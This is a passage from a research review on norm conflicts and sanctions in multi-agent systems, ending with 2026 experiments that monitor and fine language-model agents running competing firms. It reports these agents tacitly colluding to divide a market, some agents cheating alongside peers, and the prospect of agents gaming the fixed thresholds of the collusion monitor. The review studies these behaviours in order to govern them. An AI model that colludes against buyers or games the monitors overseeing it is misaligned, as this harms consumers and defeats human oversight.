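The software also seems to apply domain axioms too broadly to prohibitions. When one action consists of several others, it transfers any norm on the whole action to each part. This is right for obligations, since an agent that must evacuate people must also carry out each step. But if a firm forbids an agent to close customer accounts, and closing an account consists of refunding the balance and deleting the record, the software would extend the ban to all refunds. It would then report a false conflict if the agent also had a duty to refund overpayments.

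Delegation can cause a conflict even when nobody has been given two conflicting roles. Suppose the finance director obliges the purchasing manager to pay the €1,400 invoice, and the manager may pass payments on to clerks. No conflict exists until the duty reaches agent a1, which is both a clerk and a controller. A rule that kept buyers and controllers apart would not prevent this, because a1 has never been a buyer. Vasconcelos and colleagues represent permitted delegations as another kind of axiom, so the software can follow the duty from the manager to a1 and find that it conflicts with the limit. They add that the software must also detect loops, in which a duty returns to an agent that has already passed it on.

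The form of delegation can decide which norm prevails. In the article's military example, a lieutenant who must carry out reconnaissance for a commander passes the work to a sergeant, who still answers to the commander. When the sergeant passes part of it to a soldier, the soldier answers to the sergeant. In the firm, suppose the chief accountant issued the limit and ranks below the finance director but above the purchasing manager. Under *lex superior*, the duty prevails if a1 answers to the director for the delegated payment, and the limit prevails if a1 answers to the manager. Because the invoice and the agent are the same in both cases, a firm that used this policy would need to record whom the agent answers to for each delegated task.

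### Duties that pass between activities

A central program that holds every norm can become a bottleneck, and the whole system depends on it. In *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*, Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007) instead give each activity its own store of norms and messages. Rules connect the stores, so an agent's action in one activity can create or remove a norm in another.

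They illustrate this with an online marketplace that has separate activities for registration, negotiation, contracts, payment, delivery and exit. A client called Jules must pay £400 for 350 kg of copper. When he tells the accountant, Rod, that he has paid in the payment activity, a rule creates a duty in the delivery activity for Rod, now acting as warehouse manager, to confirm to Jules that the copper has been delivered. This duty conflicts with an existing rule in the delivery activity that prohibits Rod from confirming any delivery to Jules.

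The delivery store detects the clash by unification and adds a note to the prohibition, exempting this delivery. Rod still may not confirm other deliveries to Jules. If the prohibition had covered only this delivery, the software would have deleted it. The procedure searches the store once for each new norm, so its running time grows linearly with the number of norms, whereas the central method's running time can grow exponentially.

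Gaertner and colleagues check for conflicts at run time because they consider a complete check in advance impractical. They translate the norms and activities into a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places. Agents could cause a conflict if the tokens can reach a conflicting arrangement. Checking one arrangement is quick, but the agents' choices can lead to so many that the designer could not expect an answer in a reasonable time.

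In exchange for speed, the algorithm omits constraints, which Gaertner and colleagues leave to future work, so a firm could not limit a prohibition to payments "above €1,000". It could instead forbid a1 to make any payment, but every approved invoice would then create an exception, so the prohibition would never stop an approved payment. In the published algorithm, obligations always prevail over prohibitions. Gaertner and colleagues say a designer could reverse this, for instance where agents should not act while their norms conflict.

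Each store also checks only its own norms. If the controller's limit is in the budgeting activity and the duty to pay is in the payment activity, neither store has both norms. The firm would need a rule that copies the limit to every activity where an agent can spend money. MOISE has the same problem when separate interpreters manage separate schemes.

### Ranking, rewriting and renegotiating

In their 2017 survey, Santos and colleagues classify methods by when they run, whether they can find indirect conflicts, and how they resolve conflicts. Most methods give one norm priority over the other, and the rest change a norm, as curtailment does.

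Cholvy and Cuppens resolve clashes by ranking whole roles. In their example, a Christian soldier may not kill as a Christian but must kill when ordered to as a soldier. If the soldier's role ranks higher, its norms take precedence in every clash between the two. A firm could rank controller above buyer in the same way. Such a ranking is easy to understand and can be settled at design time, but it allows no exceptions for individual norms. The controller's spending limit would apply even if an unpaid supplier was about to cut off the electricity.

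A method by Li and co-authors suits a firm whose purchasing and finance departments write their own rules. It generates the possible sequences of events, finds those in which the departments' rules conflict, and gives them to a learning program as examples of what must not happen. The program then revises the lower-ranking department's rules with as few changes as possible. Agents would start work under rules free of direct conflicts, the only kind the method covers.

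Other methods involve the agent itself. In NoA, an architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman, an agent compares each new norm with those it already has before adopting it. A later version uses the result of this comparison to renegotiate contracts. Contract negotiation in OperA has no such step.

The algorithm by Şensoy and co-authors can leave both norms unchanged and search for a plan that makes one of them expire. For example, if the duty to pay ends when the supplier cancels the invoice, a1 could return the goods and ask for a cancellation.

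Criado and co-authors also leave the decision to the agent, but base it on coherence. Their architecture, n-BDI, keeps an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and norms in connected compartments. When propositions conflict, the agent keeps the most coherent subset in each compartment and drops the rest. Roughly, a set is coherent if its members support and do not contradict each other. Santos and colleagues report that the procedure takes into account the agent's goals and beliefs and the type of conflict.

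Suppose a1's goal is to keep the office open, and it believes that the electricity company will cut off the supply if the €1,400 remains unpaid. The duty to pay fits this goal and belief better than the limit does, so a1 would probably drop the limit. If the invoice came from a stationery supplier and a1's main goal was to stay within budget, it might drop the duty instead. The main advantage of this method over a fixed ranking is that nobody has to anticipate each case.

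It also makes the firm dependent on the agent's beliefs and goals. If a1 is wrong about the electricity, it will exceed the limit for no good reason. The firm's own norms don't change, so the payment is still a breach. The firm may then impose a sanction that other kinds of agent would have weighed in advance. With curtailment, a manager can read the policy and the rewritten norm.

Santos and colleagues compare the methods by the norms and conflicts they cover, whether they guarantee properties such as correctness, and whether they include an algorithm or an implementation. A correct algorithm removes the conflicts it is designed to find, but it may not keep the norm that a sensible manager would.

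### Three norms that clash only together

Santos and colleagues also find that all the detection methods they cover compare norms in pairs. A small change to the invoice example shows why this matters. Suppose the firm replaces the limit on each invoice with a daily budget, and a1 has three norms for Friday:

- It must pay invoice A, for €600.
- It must pay invoice B, for €500.
- It may not pay out more than €1,000 in total.

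The agent can comply with any two of the three norms. It can pay both invoices if it ignores the budget, or pay either one within the budget. But paying both costs €1,100, which exceeds the budget, so it can't comply with all three. A program that only checks pairs of norms would make three comparisons and find no clash.

The method of Vasconcelos and colleagues cannot express this budget directly, because its constraints apply to the variables of a single action and the budget depends on the sum of two. Oren and co-authors draw a graph in which each norm is a point and each conflict is a line between two points. The agent then keeps a largest set of norms with no lines between them. This helps when many pairs of norms conflict, but here the graph would have no lines, so the agent would keep all three.

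Checking every larger group separately would quickly become impractical. Twenty norms form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. A program can avoid this by asking whether any course of action satisfies the whole set. For Friday, it would look for payments *a* and *b* such that:

a ≥ 600, b ≥ 500, a + b ≤ 1000

No such payments exist, and a constraint solver would find this at once.

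Some of the work in the survey takes this wider view. Günay and Yolum call an agent's commitments feasible if the agent can fulfil all of them, and they test this with constraint solving. If the commitments are not feasible, the agent may be able to delegate one to another agent with enough resources. BOID also takes into account all the items it ranks when it resolves a conflict, but the only norms it can represent are obligations, so the budget would have to be reformulated.

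Esteva and colleagues' consistency test for electronic institutions could find the Friday clash if the designer restricted the search to runs in which both invoices are due that day. A satisfiability checker could also find it if the designer wrote all three norms in the temporal logic proposed for MOISE.

A joint test shows that a1 cannot comply, but the firm still has to decide whether to postpone invoice A, postpone invoice B or raise the budget by €100. Policies for pairs of norms help little with this choice. *Lex superior*, for example, might put the budget above both duties, but it would not determine which supplier has to wait.

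## Organizations that punish and agents that weigh the punishment

Curtailment rewrites a norm so that the agent can comply with what is left. Researchers at Utrecht University instead kept both norms in force and let the agent break either. Their organization is a program that monitors agents' actions, classifies some of the results as violations and applies sanctions. With colleagues at the University of Nottingham, they also designed a language for agents that know the sanctions in advance and can decide that a breach is worth the penalty.

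*Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?*, by Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, compares this kind of organization to Big Brother because it assesses everything the agents do, though it only reacts to their actions. The paper points out that S-Moise+ had no way to detect whether an agent had met its obligations. MOISE's later language, NPL, closed this gap.

### Facts, violations and fines

The program keeps brute facts separate from normative facts. A brute fact describes the world, for example that a passenger is on a train without a ticket. A normative fact is a judgement about the world, for example that the passenger has committed a violation. The designer connects them with rules:

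- A counts-as rule states which facts amount to a violation.
- A sanction rule states which new brute fact, such as a fine, follows from a violation.
- A regimentation rule describes a state that must never occur, and the program blocks any action that would lead to it.

Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give a small railway example with one rule of each type:

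```
at_platform(X), not ticket(X)  =>  viol_ticket(X)
viol_ticket(X)                 =>  fined(X,25)
in_train(X), not ticket(X)     =>  viol⊥(X)
```

X stands for any passenger, the fine is in euros, and viol⊥ marks the state that must never occur. Whenever a passenger acts, the program runs through one cycle:

1. It works out what the brute facts would be after the action.
2. If a regimentation rule applies to those facts, it blocks the action and leaves everything as it was.
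3. Otherwise, it carries out the action and applies the counts-as rules to find violations.
4. It applies the sanction rules to the violations and adds the results to the brute facts.

In the published example, the passenger plans to enter the platform and board the train without buying a ticket. The last two rows of this table extend the example to show what would happen if the passenger then bought one.

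| Action | Brute facts after the action | Response of the program |
|---|---|---|
| enter | on the platform, no ticket | records a violation and a €25 fine |
| embark | would be on the train, no ticket | blocks the action |
| buy a ticket | on the platform, with a ticket | none |
| embark | on the train, with a ticket | none |

The program imposes the fine itself, whereas the 2010 version of NPL leaves this to another agent. The fine stays on record after the passenger buys a ticket, because it is a brute fact. But the brute facts form a set, so adding an identical fine would change nothing. A firm that fined its agents would therefore need to include something like the invoice number in each fine.

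A sanction can itself cause a violation. Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe a driver who runs a red light and whose fine overdraws their bank account, which breaks a bank rule. The program ends the cycle after imposing the fine, so it doesn't punish the overdraft in that cycle. The designer can make the program repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes, but badly written rules could then keep it running forever.

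The program also doesn't have to check every action immediately. In more liberal versions, sanctions may arrive later, as with a speed camera, or detection may run separately from the agents' actions. A shopper could then take an item without paying and return it before anyone checks. Similarly, a firm that reviewed payments only at night would miss an agent that exceeded its limit in the morning and got a refund by the evening.

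Tinnemeier and colleagues add rules about roles and past events. In their version of the railway, the program fines a passenger 50 credits for a first ride without a ticket and blocks a second attempt. They also use regimentation to stop a conference reviewer from being an author. A firm could separate its buyers and controllers with a similar rule:

F(rea(i, buyer) ∧ rea(i, controller)) ⇒ viol⊥

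Here rea(i, buyer) means that agent i holds the role of buyer, and F means "at some point in the recorded history". As in OperA, an agent may combine any two roles unless the designer forbids it.

If the firm allows the combination, the program does not detect the conflict over the €1,400 invoice and punishes the agent whether or not it pays.

### How an N-2APL agent decides

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language for agents that choose between their own goals and the organization's norms. It extends 2APL, a language for programming agents with beliefs, goals and plans. The organization sends each norm to the agent in a message that includes the sanction. The agent adopts obligations as goals with deadlines. It stores prohibitions separately and checks its plans against them.

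The agent's programmer supplies a single ranking of the agent's own goals and the sanctions it might face. A norm's rank is the rank of avoiding its sanction. Alechina and colleagues explain in a footnote that the agent does not value fulfilling an obligation in itself. A "social" agent, as in BOID, ranks its obligations above its own goals, while a "selfish" agent does the reverse and, in the worst case, incurs every sanction the organization can impose.

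The ranking is ordinal, with an order but no amounts. An agent will always accept any number of lower-ranked sanctions to avoid one higher-ranked sanction. For example, an agent that ranks a late review for a major conference as worse than one for a workshop would miss ten workshop deadlines to meet the conference deadline.

For each plan, the programmer states how long it takes and what effects its actions have. The programmer also marks some plans as atomic, which means that the agent can carry out only one of them at a time. Other plans can run in parallel. The agent then builds its schedule as follows:

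1. It takes the available plans in order of rank, starting with the highest.
2. It checks whether the plan can finish by its deadline. An atomic plan must also fit in without making any atomic plan already on the schedule late.
3. It checks whether the plan would break a prohibition that ranks above the plan's own goal.
4. It keeps the plan if it passes both checks and drops it otherwise.

Alechina and colleagues describe a reviewer with two papers to review and a family emergency. Suppose it is nine in the morning and each of the three tasks takes three hours (all times here are invented). The emergency has the highest priority and must be dealt with by noon. Both reviews are due at five, but the sanction for being late is heavier for paper 2. The agent schedules the emergency from nine to noon and the review of paper 2 from noon to three. Reviewing paper 1 would then take until six, past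 the deadline, so the agent drops it and accepts the sanction.

### The sense in which the agent is rational

Alechina and colleagues first consider a perfectly rational agent, which always commits to the best possible set of plans. Finding that set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore adopt a weaker standard, under which the agent commits to a "preference-maximal" set. The agent can carry out all the plans in this set on time, and it leaves out another plan only if that plan cannot be finished on time, does not fit alongside plans of equal or higher rank, or would break a prohibition of equal or higher rank.

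They prove that N-2APL agents meet this standard and that the time needed to build a schedule grows only with the square of the number of plans. But a preference-maximal set need not be the best. Suppose three plans have the same rank, but one takes all day and the other two take half a day each. The agent may choose the day-long plan and achieve one goal when it could have achieved two.

The proof also depends on restrictions in the language. Prohibitions can't have deadlines, for instance, so a firm couldn't give an N-2APL agent a spending ban that expires on 31 March. If prohibitions had deadlines, a rational agent could no longer be sure of finding a schedule in a reasonable time. The programmer must also know in advance how long each plan takes, which is easier for a bank transfer than for a negotiation with a supplier.

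The result concerns only whether the agent follows its ranking, so an agent whose ranking is foolish or harmful to the firm can be just as rational in this sense.

### The invoice under two penalty schedules

The organization's side of the invoice example can be written in 2OPL, the Utrecht group's language for programming organizations. These norms are invented and the notation is simplified:

```
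norm(pay_invoice(A,Inv),
     (buyer(A), approved(Inv,A), clock(Now)),
     obligation(A, [paid(Inv)], Now + 5 days, [late_penalty(A,Inv)]))

norm(limit(A,Inv),
     (controller(A), approved(Inv,A)),
     prohibition(A, [over_limit(A,Inv)], [limit_penalty(A,Inv)]))
```

`approved(Inv,A)` means that a manager has approved the invoice and assigned it to agent A. `over_limit(A,Inv)` becomes true when A has paid more than €1,000 on the invoice in total, including instalments. Suppose that the firm deducts points as a penalty and that the agent's programmer ranks sanctions by the number of points. The firm could choose either of these invented schedules:

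| Schedule | Penalty for late payment | Penalty for exceeding the limit | What the agent does with the €1,400 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deadline | 500 points | 100 points | pays on time and loses 100 points |
| Strict limit | 100 points | 500 points | does not pay and loses 100 points |

Under the strict deadline, the agent adopts payment as a goal and finds a plan to transfer €1,400, which takes an hour and easily meets the deadline. The plan would break the limit, but avoiding the 500-point penalty ranks above avoiding the 100-point one, so the agent keeps it. The agent makes the transfer, and the organization deducts 100 points.

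Under the strict limit, the agent drops the same plan because it fails the check against prohibitions. Five days later, the organization deducts 100 points for late payment. If the programmer had also written a plan for passing large invoices to another buyer, the agent could have satisfied both norms, since the obligation requires only that the invoice be paid.

The agent pays the €600 invoice under either schedule because paying it doesn't break the limit. If both penalties ranked equally, it would also pay the €1,400 invoice, because the scheduling algorithm drops a plan only if the prohibition ranks strictly higher.

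The supplier could wait indefinitely under the strict limit. N-2APL agents abandon an obligation once its deadline has passed, because they can no longer avoid the sanction and the organization imposes it only once. The firm would need another norm, such as one that obliges a manager to settle any overdue invoice within two days.

The agent also checks each plan separately against the prohibitions, so with the two Friday invoices and the daily budget, it would schedule both payments and incur a sanction it had not considered. Paying the €1,400 in two instalments of €700 could cause the same problem, unless the programmer had made the effects of a payment depend on earlier ones.

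### Who decides which norm matters more

The agent now resolves the clash over the €1,400 itself, so no designer has to foresee it. The firm influences the result only through the penalties, which in effect rank the norms. If the penalty for late payment is higher than the penalty for exceeding the spending limit, the agent will exceed the limit, even if managers believe the limit matters more and say so in the staff handbook.

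The firm therefore has to set penalties for different norms together. If the purchasing department sets the penalty for late payment and the finance department sets the one for exceeding the limit, each can make its own norm prevail by raising its penalty, without discussing with the other whether suppliers or budgets should come first.

Exemptions can also change the decisions of agents that weigh punishments. In MOISE, the firm could spare an agent an unfair fine by exempting controllers from the penalty for paying large invoices late. But an N-2APL agent that learned of this exemption would have no reason left to pay the €1,400 invoice, so it would obey the limit instead.

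All this assumes that the agent's ranking follows the firm's penalties. In N-2APL, the programmer sets the ranking, and the firm may not know it if the agent comes from outside. If a supplier's programmer ranked the goal of getting invoices paid above every sanction, the firm could not change what the agent does by raising its penalty for exceeding the limit. Researchers have also applied fines to language-model agents, where the difficulty is greater because nobody has written down a ranking for them.

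### When a fine becomes a price

An agent that can plan to incur a sanction may treat it as a price for breaking the rule. The controller's limit is meant to stop large payments, but under the strict deadline the agent can make one whenever it is willing to lose 100 points. One sanction that Tinnemeier and colleagues propose is explicitly a price, since it charges authors a higher entrance fee if they register for a conference after the closing date. Allowing a violation in exchange for a penalty is reasonable for late registration, where the fee can cover the extra work, but less so for a limit that protects the firm against fraud, where the loss could be far greater than the agent's penalty.

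Sanctions in N-2APL have only an ordinal ranking, so they can't be added together as prices can. If the programmer ranks the penalty for exceeding the limit above everything else, the agent will leave any number of invoices overdue rather than exceed the limit once. The penalty then works almost like a ban and is just as inflexible.

A better reply to the objection is that a firm doesn't have to enforce every norm through penalties. Tinnemeier and colleagues charge authors for registering late but block late registration by anyone else. Similarly, the firm could let a controller exceed the €1,000 limit to pay an electricity bill, with a penalty, but block all other payments above that limit. It could also allow each agent one breach and block any further ones, as in the railway example. The firm would then have to decide which breaches it could tolerate, which seems a more useful question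 than how many points to deduct for each.

Blocking works only if the organization can predict an action's effects. Tinnemeier and colleagues recommend sanctions especially for actions whose effects the system can't determine. An agent also needs a plan for when a payment is blocked. 2APL has rules for repairing failed plans, so a programmer could have the agent refer the invoice to a manager.

### What researchers built and tested

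Much of the evidence concerns whether the programs follow their own definitions. *Normative multi-agent programs and their logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2009) presents a logic for verifying programs written in a simplified version of the organization language. Aştefănoaei and colleagues built a prototype in Maude, a system for running and checking formal specifications. They tested the railway example with a model checker, which searches all possible runs for one that violates a given property.

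The checker confirmed that a passenger who enters the platform without a ticket always gets a fine. It found a run in which the passenger boards without a ticket only when the regimentation rule was switched off. With the rule on, this passenger cannot board at all because its plan contains no step for buying a ticket, so it stays on the platform and the whole system halts.

Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, describe what they believe is the first implementation of N-2APL. They connected it to 2OPL through a tuple space, a shared store in which programs post and look up records. When a norm comes into force, the organization posts it there, and the agent concerned receives a notification. This version of 2OPL punishes violations but does not block actions, so a firm that wanted to punish violations of some norms and prevent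 violations of others would have to add the blocking itself.

They tried the system on GeoSense, a game in which players with smartphones search a real area, such as a park, for a virtual truck carrying radioactive waste. The truck loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. A pursuer loses 300 points if it fails to take a radiation reading within 15 seconds of a request. The truck's programmer ranked reaching its destination above avoiding the 500-point loss, and avoiding that loss above dropping some of the waste. The truck will therefore cross a forbidden area to reach its destination but not to drop waste.

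People normally play GeoSense, but only software agents took part in this version. Dybalova and colleagues use the game to show that the parts work together and that an agent can break a norm deliberately. They do not measure how often the agents broke norms or whether the sanctions improved their behaviour. They note that the organization can punish only individual agents. If a firm obliged its buyers as a group to pay an invoice and none of them did, this version of the system could not sanction the group.

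## A governance graph tested on language-model agents

Language-model agents have no written ranking of sanctions like the one in N-2APL, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether sanctions change their behaviour. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of competing firms and tried to stop the agents from dividing a market among themselves. Their main tool was a governance graph, a public list of the statuses an agent can have and the sanctions or repairs that move an agent from one status to another.

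They used electronic institutions such as AMELI as the model for the software that runs the graph. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) places their work in the same tradition and points out that researchers in that tradition mostly asserted that an institution's guarantees hold whatever agents it contains.

### A market that two firms can divide

The experiment uses a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. Each of the two firms can make a combined total of up to 100 units of products A and B per round. Firm 1 makes A for $40 and B for $50, while Firm 2 makes A for $50 and B for $40. The agents can't send each other messages. They see up to 30 rounds of quantities, prices, profits and market shares, and keep notes for later rounds.

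Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took this market from Lin and co-authors, who built their agents on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. In all ten runs that Lin and co-authors report with opposite costs, the agents divided the market. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' version, the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total supply. In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the benchmark for competition, each firm maximizes its own profit given what the other produces. Each then makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both prices are about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 per round.

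Now suppose Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, while Firm 2 does the reverse. Both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Firm 2 could earn another $200 that round, at Firm 1's expense, by also making 20 units of A. Each firm passes up this gain as long as the other does too, and buyers pay more. Dividing the market therefore counts as collusion even though the firms have never agreed to it.

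Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The score depends on how much each firm specializes and how much one firm dominates each product, both relative to the competitive benchmark. The table applies their definitions to four possible outcomes, with prices and profits calculated from the formula above.

| Outcome | Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
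|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47, 27 | $63 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Full division | 60, 0 | $70 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Division with overproduction | 80, 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| Both firms restrict both products | 30, 30 | $70 | $1,500 | 0 |

The agents in Lin and co-authors' study often settled near 80 and 5. If those figures are units, buyers paid less than they would have under competition, yet the run would count as severe collusion. Two firms that cut the supply of both products equally would score 0 while charging the same price as under full division. The tier measures how far the firms have divided the market, but not how much that division costs buyers. The main results include profits but no prices.

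### Three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instructed every agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit. They then ran the market under three regimes:

- Ungoverned: the agents had no rules against collusion.
- Constitutional: every prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. Firms that ignored it faced no consequences.
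- Institutional: software monitored the market and imposed sanctions. Each round, every agent received a notice with both firms' current status.

### From market data to a sanction

The institutional regime begins with a manifest, a machine-readable file that declares every status, every permitted move between them, and the size of the fines. The rules follow ABDICO, a grammar that extends the one Crawford and Ostrom developed for human institutions. The right-hand column shows an invented version of the controller's limit.

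| Part of the rule | Published example | Controller's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute (who) | a firm | a budget controller |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | must | must not |
| Aim | choose independently | pay more than €1,000 |
| Object | the quantities it produces | on any one invoice |
| Condition | the software finds evidence of collusion | the payment record shows a higher total |
| Or else | the firm moves from active to warned | the agent moves from active to warned |

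The "or else" clause is central to the companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), also called *Institutional AI*. They argue that a prohibition in a prompt lacks this clause, so whether an agent complies depends on its disposition. Humans may follow such a norm out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents. They therefore want compliance to be the agent's best option whatever its disposition.

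Each round, the software works through these steps:

1. A program called the Oracle checks the market data against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for firms that change their output together, output that stays too similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialize. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case.
2. A policy program compares the case with the firm's current status and requests a move to another status.
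3. A program called the Controller checks that the manifest declares this move and that any waiting period has passed. It then changes the firm's status, applies the sanction and records both in a log that allows additions but no edits.

The statuses, in order of severity, are active, warned, fined and suspended. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit by diversifying its output for two rounds in a row, then spend it to lower its fine rate by one level.

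Unlike AMELI, the Controller enforces its rules instead of regimenting them: a firm can produce whatever quantities its agent chooses, except during a suspension.

### How large a sanction has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state a condition under which a firm that cares only about profit should stop colluding:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction, including any later suspension.

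With the figures above, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444 = $356. Suppose a sanction costs a firm $1,200. If p is 25%, the expected loss is $300 and dividing the market is still profitable. If p is 30%, the expected loss is $360, just enough to deter the firm from dividing the market.

The same formula shows how often the software would have to fine a firm that divides the market completely, if the fine were its only loss:

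| Fine rate | Fine on a profit of $1,800 | Share of rounds with a fine needed to deter the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | at least 57% |
| 75% | $1,350 | at least 27% |
| 100% | $1,800 | at least 20% |

The gain and the risk must be compared over the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define the gain, Δπ, per round but the probability of a loss, p, over a monitoring window. If the window lasts five rounds, the firm gains 5 × $356 = $1,780 in that time, far more than the expected loss of $360 from a 30% chance of losing $1,200.

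The agents also couldn't calculate p. The manifest is public, but their prompts contained only the notices, which list the kinds of behaviour under review but not the thresholds. An agent could learn the risk only from its own sanctions and its rival's.

Pierucci and colleagues use a simpler condition: the sanction must exceed the largest gain from breaking the rule. This condition leaves out p, so it assumes that the software catches every breach. They also argue that a designer needs to verify a governance graph only once, however many agents it governs. That seems too optimistic, because the gain from collusion changes with the number of firms, so the designer would have to check the sanctions again when another firm joined.

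### Less division under the graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
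| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The mean tier fell under the governance graph in all six combinations, a consistent improvement. A test that treats each combination as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six observations. However, six combinations of three models are a small sample.

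The written prohibition had almost no effect on average, but its effect differed greatly between models. Grok-4 Fast divided the market less when its prompt contained the prohibition, while GPT-5 Mini divided it more. A firm that tested the same text on only one of these models could have concluded either that the prohibition reduces market division or that it increases market division.

Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work by Keppo and co-authors in which agents that differed colluded less, so the result for mixed pairs may not hold in other markets.

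The models are small and date from 2025, and newer models can behave very differently from each other. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a chance to cheat. When their peer stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. That experiment did not test sanctions, but it suggests that a firm should repeat any test of its rules when it changes models.

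### Sanctions and false alarms

Across the 90 governed runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. At least one firm received a warning or a sanction in 81 runs, and the first took effect around round five on average. In most runs, then, the rules alone did not keep firms from being warned or sanctioned, and any improvement came after the software had intervened.

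Some of these interventions may have been false alarms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, even though this meant missing some early collusion, but they do not report how often the Oracle was wrong. About 43 governed runs ended in tier 1, close to competition, and only nine runs had no intervention, so the software must have intervened in at least 34 of the tier 1 runs. Either the firms in those runs began to divide the market and then stopped, or the Oracle opened cases against firms that were competing. One could test this by running the Oracle on two simple programs that always produce the competitive quantities and counting the cases it opens.

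A firm can also come under suspicion because of its rival's actions. If Firm 2 stops making A, Firm 1 becomes the only supplier of A even if its own output hasn't changed. A rule about market concentration could then keep Firm 1 from regaining good standing.

The Oracle also monitors nearly the same measures that determine the tier, so a firm could make just enough of its second product to stay below the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits were 16% lower than in the ungoverned market, which suggests that the change was substantive, but the fines account for some of the difference.

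### Notices or fines

The governance graph combined several measures that the written prohibition lacked. It sent each firm a notice every round that described the firm's situation and included advice to "diversify across commodities". An agent that followed this advice would lower its tier even if it ignored the fines. In one GPT-5 Mini run, the notice in round 25 still listed a penalty rate of 100% of profits, although the firm's most recent fine was in round 11. The firm may have responded to the money it had lost, the threat of losing more, or the advice.

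Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the prominence of the fines and the timing of the credits while choosing their settings, but they do not report the effect of each. A cleaner experiment would test notices and fines together, notices alone, fines alone, and neither. It would also either remove the advice to diversify or add it to the written prohibition.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, comes closer to separating the effect of financial penalties from the effect of prompt wording. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices in a simulated market, and Garra measured the results on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Without regulation, the index averaged 0.57 under a prompt that stressed profitability. It fell to 0.24 when the prompt also warned of monitoring, and to 0.08 when, instead of a warning, the software deducted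 a hidden penalty from the firms' profits. The agents did not know the penalty formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.

Lower profits alone can therefore change an agent's prices. But Garra used only seven runs per condition, and he tested for significant differences between two prompts, not between regulated and unregulated markets. Under the second prompt, which encouraged undercutting, average prices were already below the competitive level, and neither the warning nor the hidden penalty lowered them further.

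The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a less successful test of fines. A language model called the Warden could fine two pricing agents built on a small DeepSeek model. The agents' share of the possible gain from collusion fell only from 44% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The paper contrasts this with the larger effect in the Cournot market.

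The size of the fines may explain the difference. They came to a few percent of profit, while collusion had raised each firm's profit from 22.3 to 27.4, a gain equal to about 18% of profit. Under the deterrence condition, such small fines should have little effect. The Warden also relied on a model's judgement, whereas the Oracle and Controller followed fixed rules.

Other interventions also affect models differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tried logging the agents' prices, asking for one revision, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, and asking for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive level under all three interventions.

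Written rules sometimes work well. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tested agents on delegated tasks in which following the rules became increasingly disadvantageous. Without an institution, the violation rate rose from 0% to 20.8% as this pressure grew. Agents with a written constitution committed no violations in 384 episodes, compared with 27 for a shorter prompt and 22 for a guard written in code. The conditions gave agents different information, so this doesn't show that written rules generally work better than code. But the result counts against any general claim that written prohibitions fail under pressure.

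No other team appears to have published a replication of the governance-graph experiment. Together, the studies support the narrower conclusion that automatic sanctions can change the behaviour of some language-model agents when the sanctions are large enough and reduce something the agents have been told to maximize.

### What a fine means to an agent that does not seek profit

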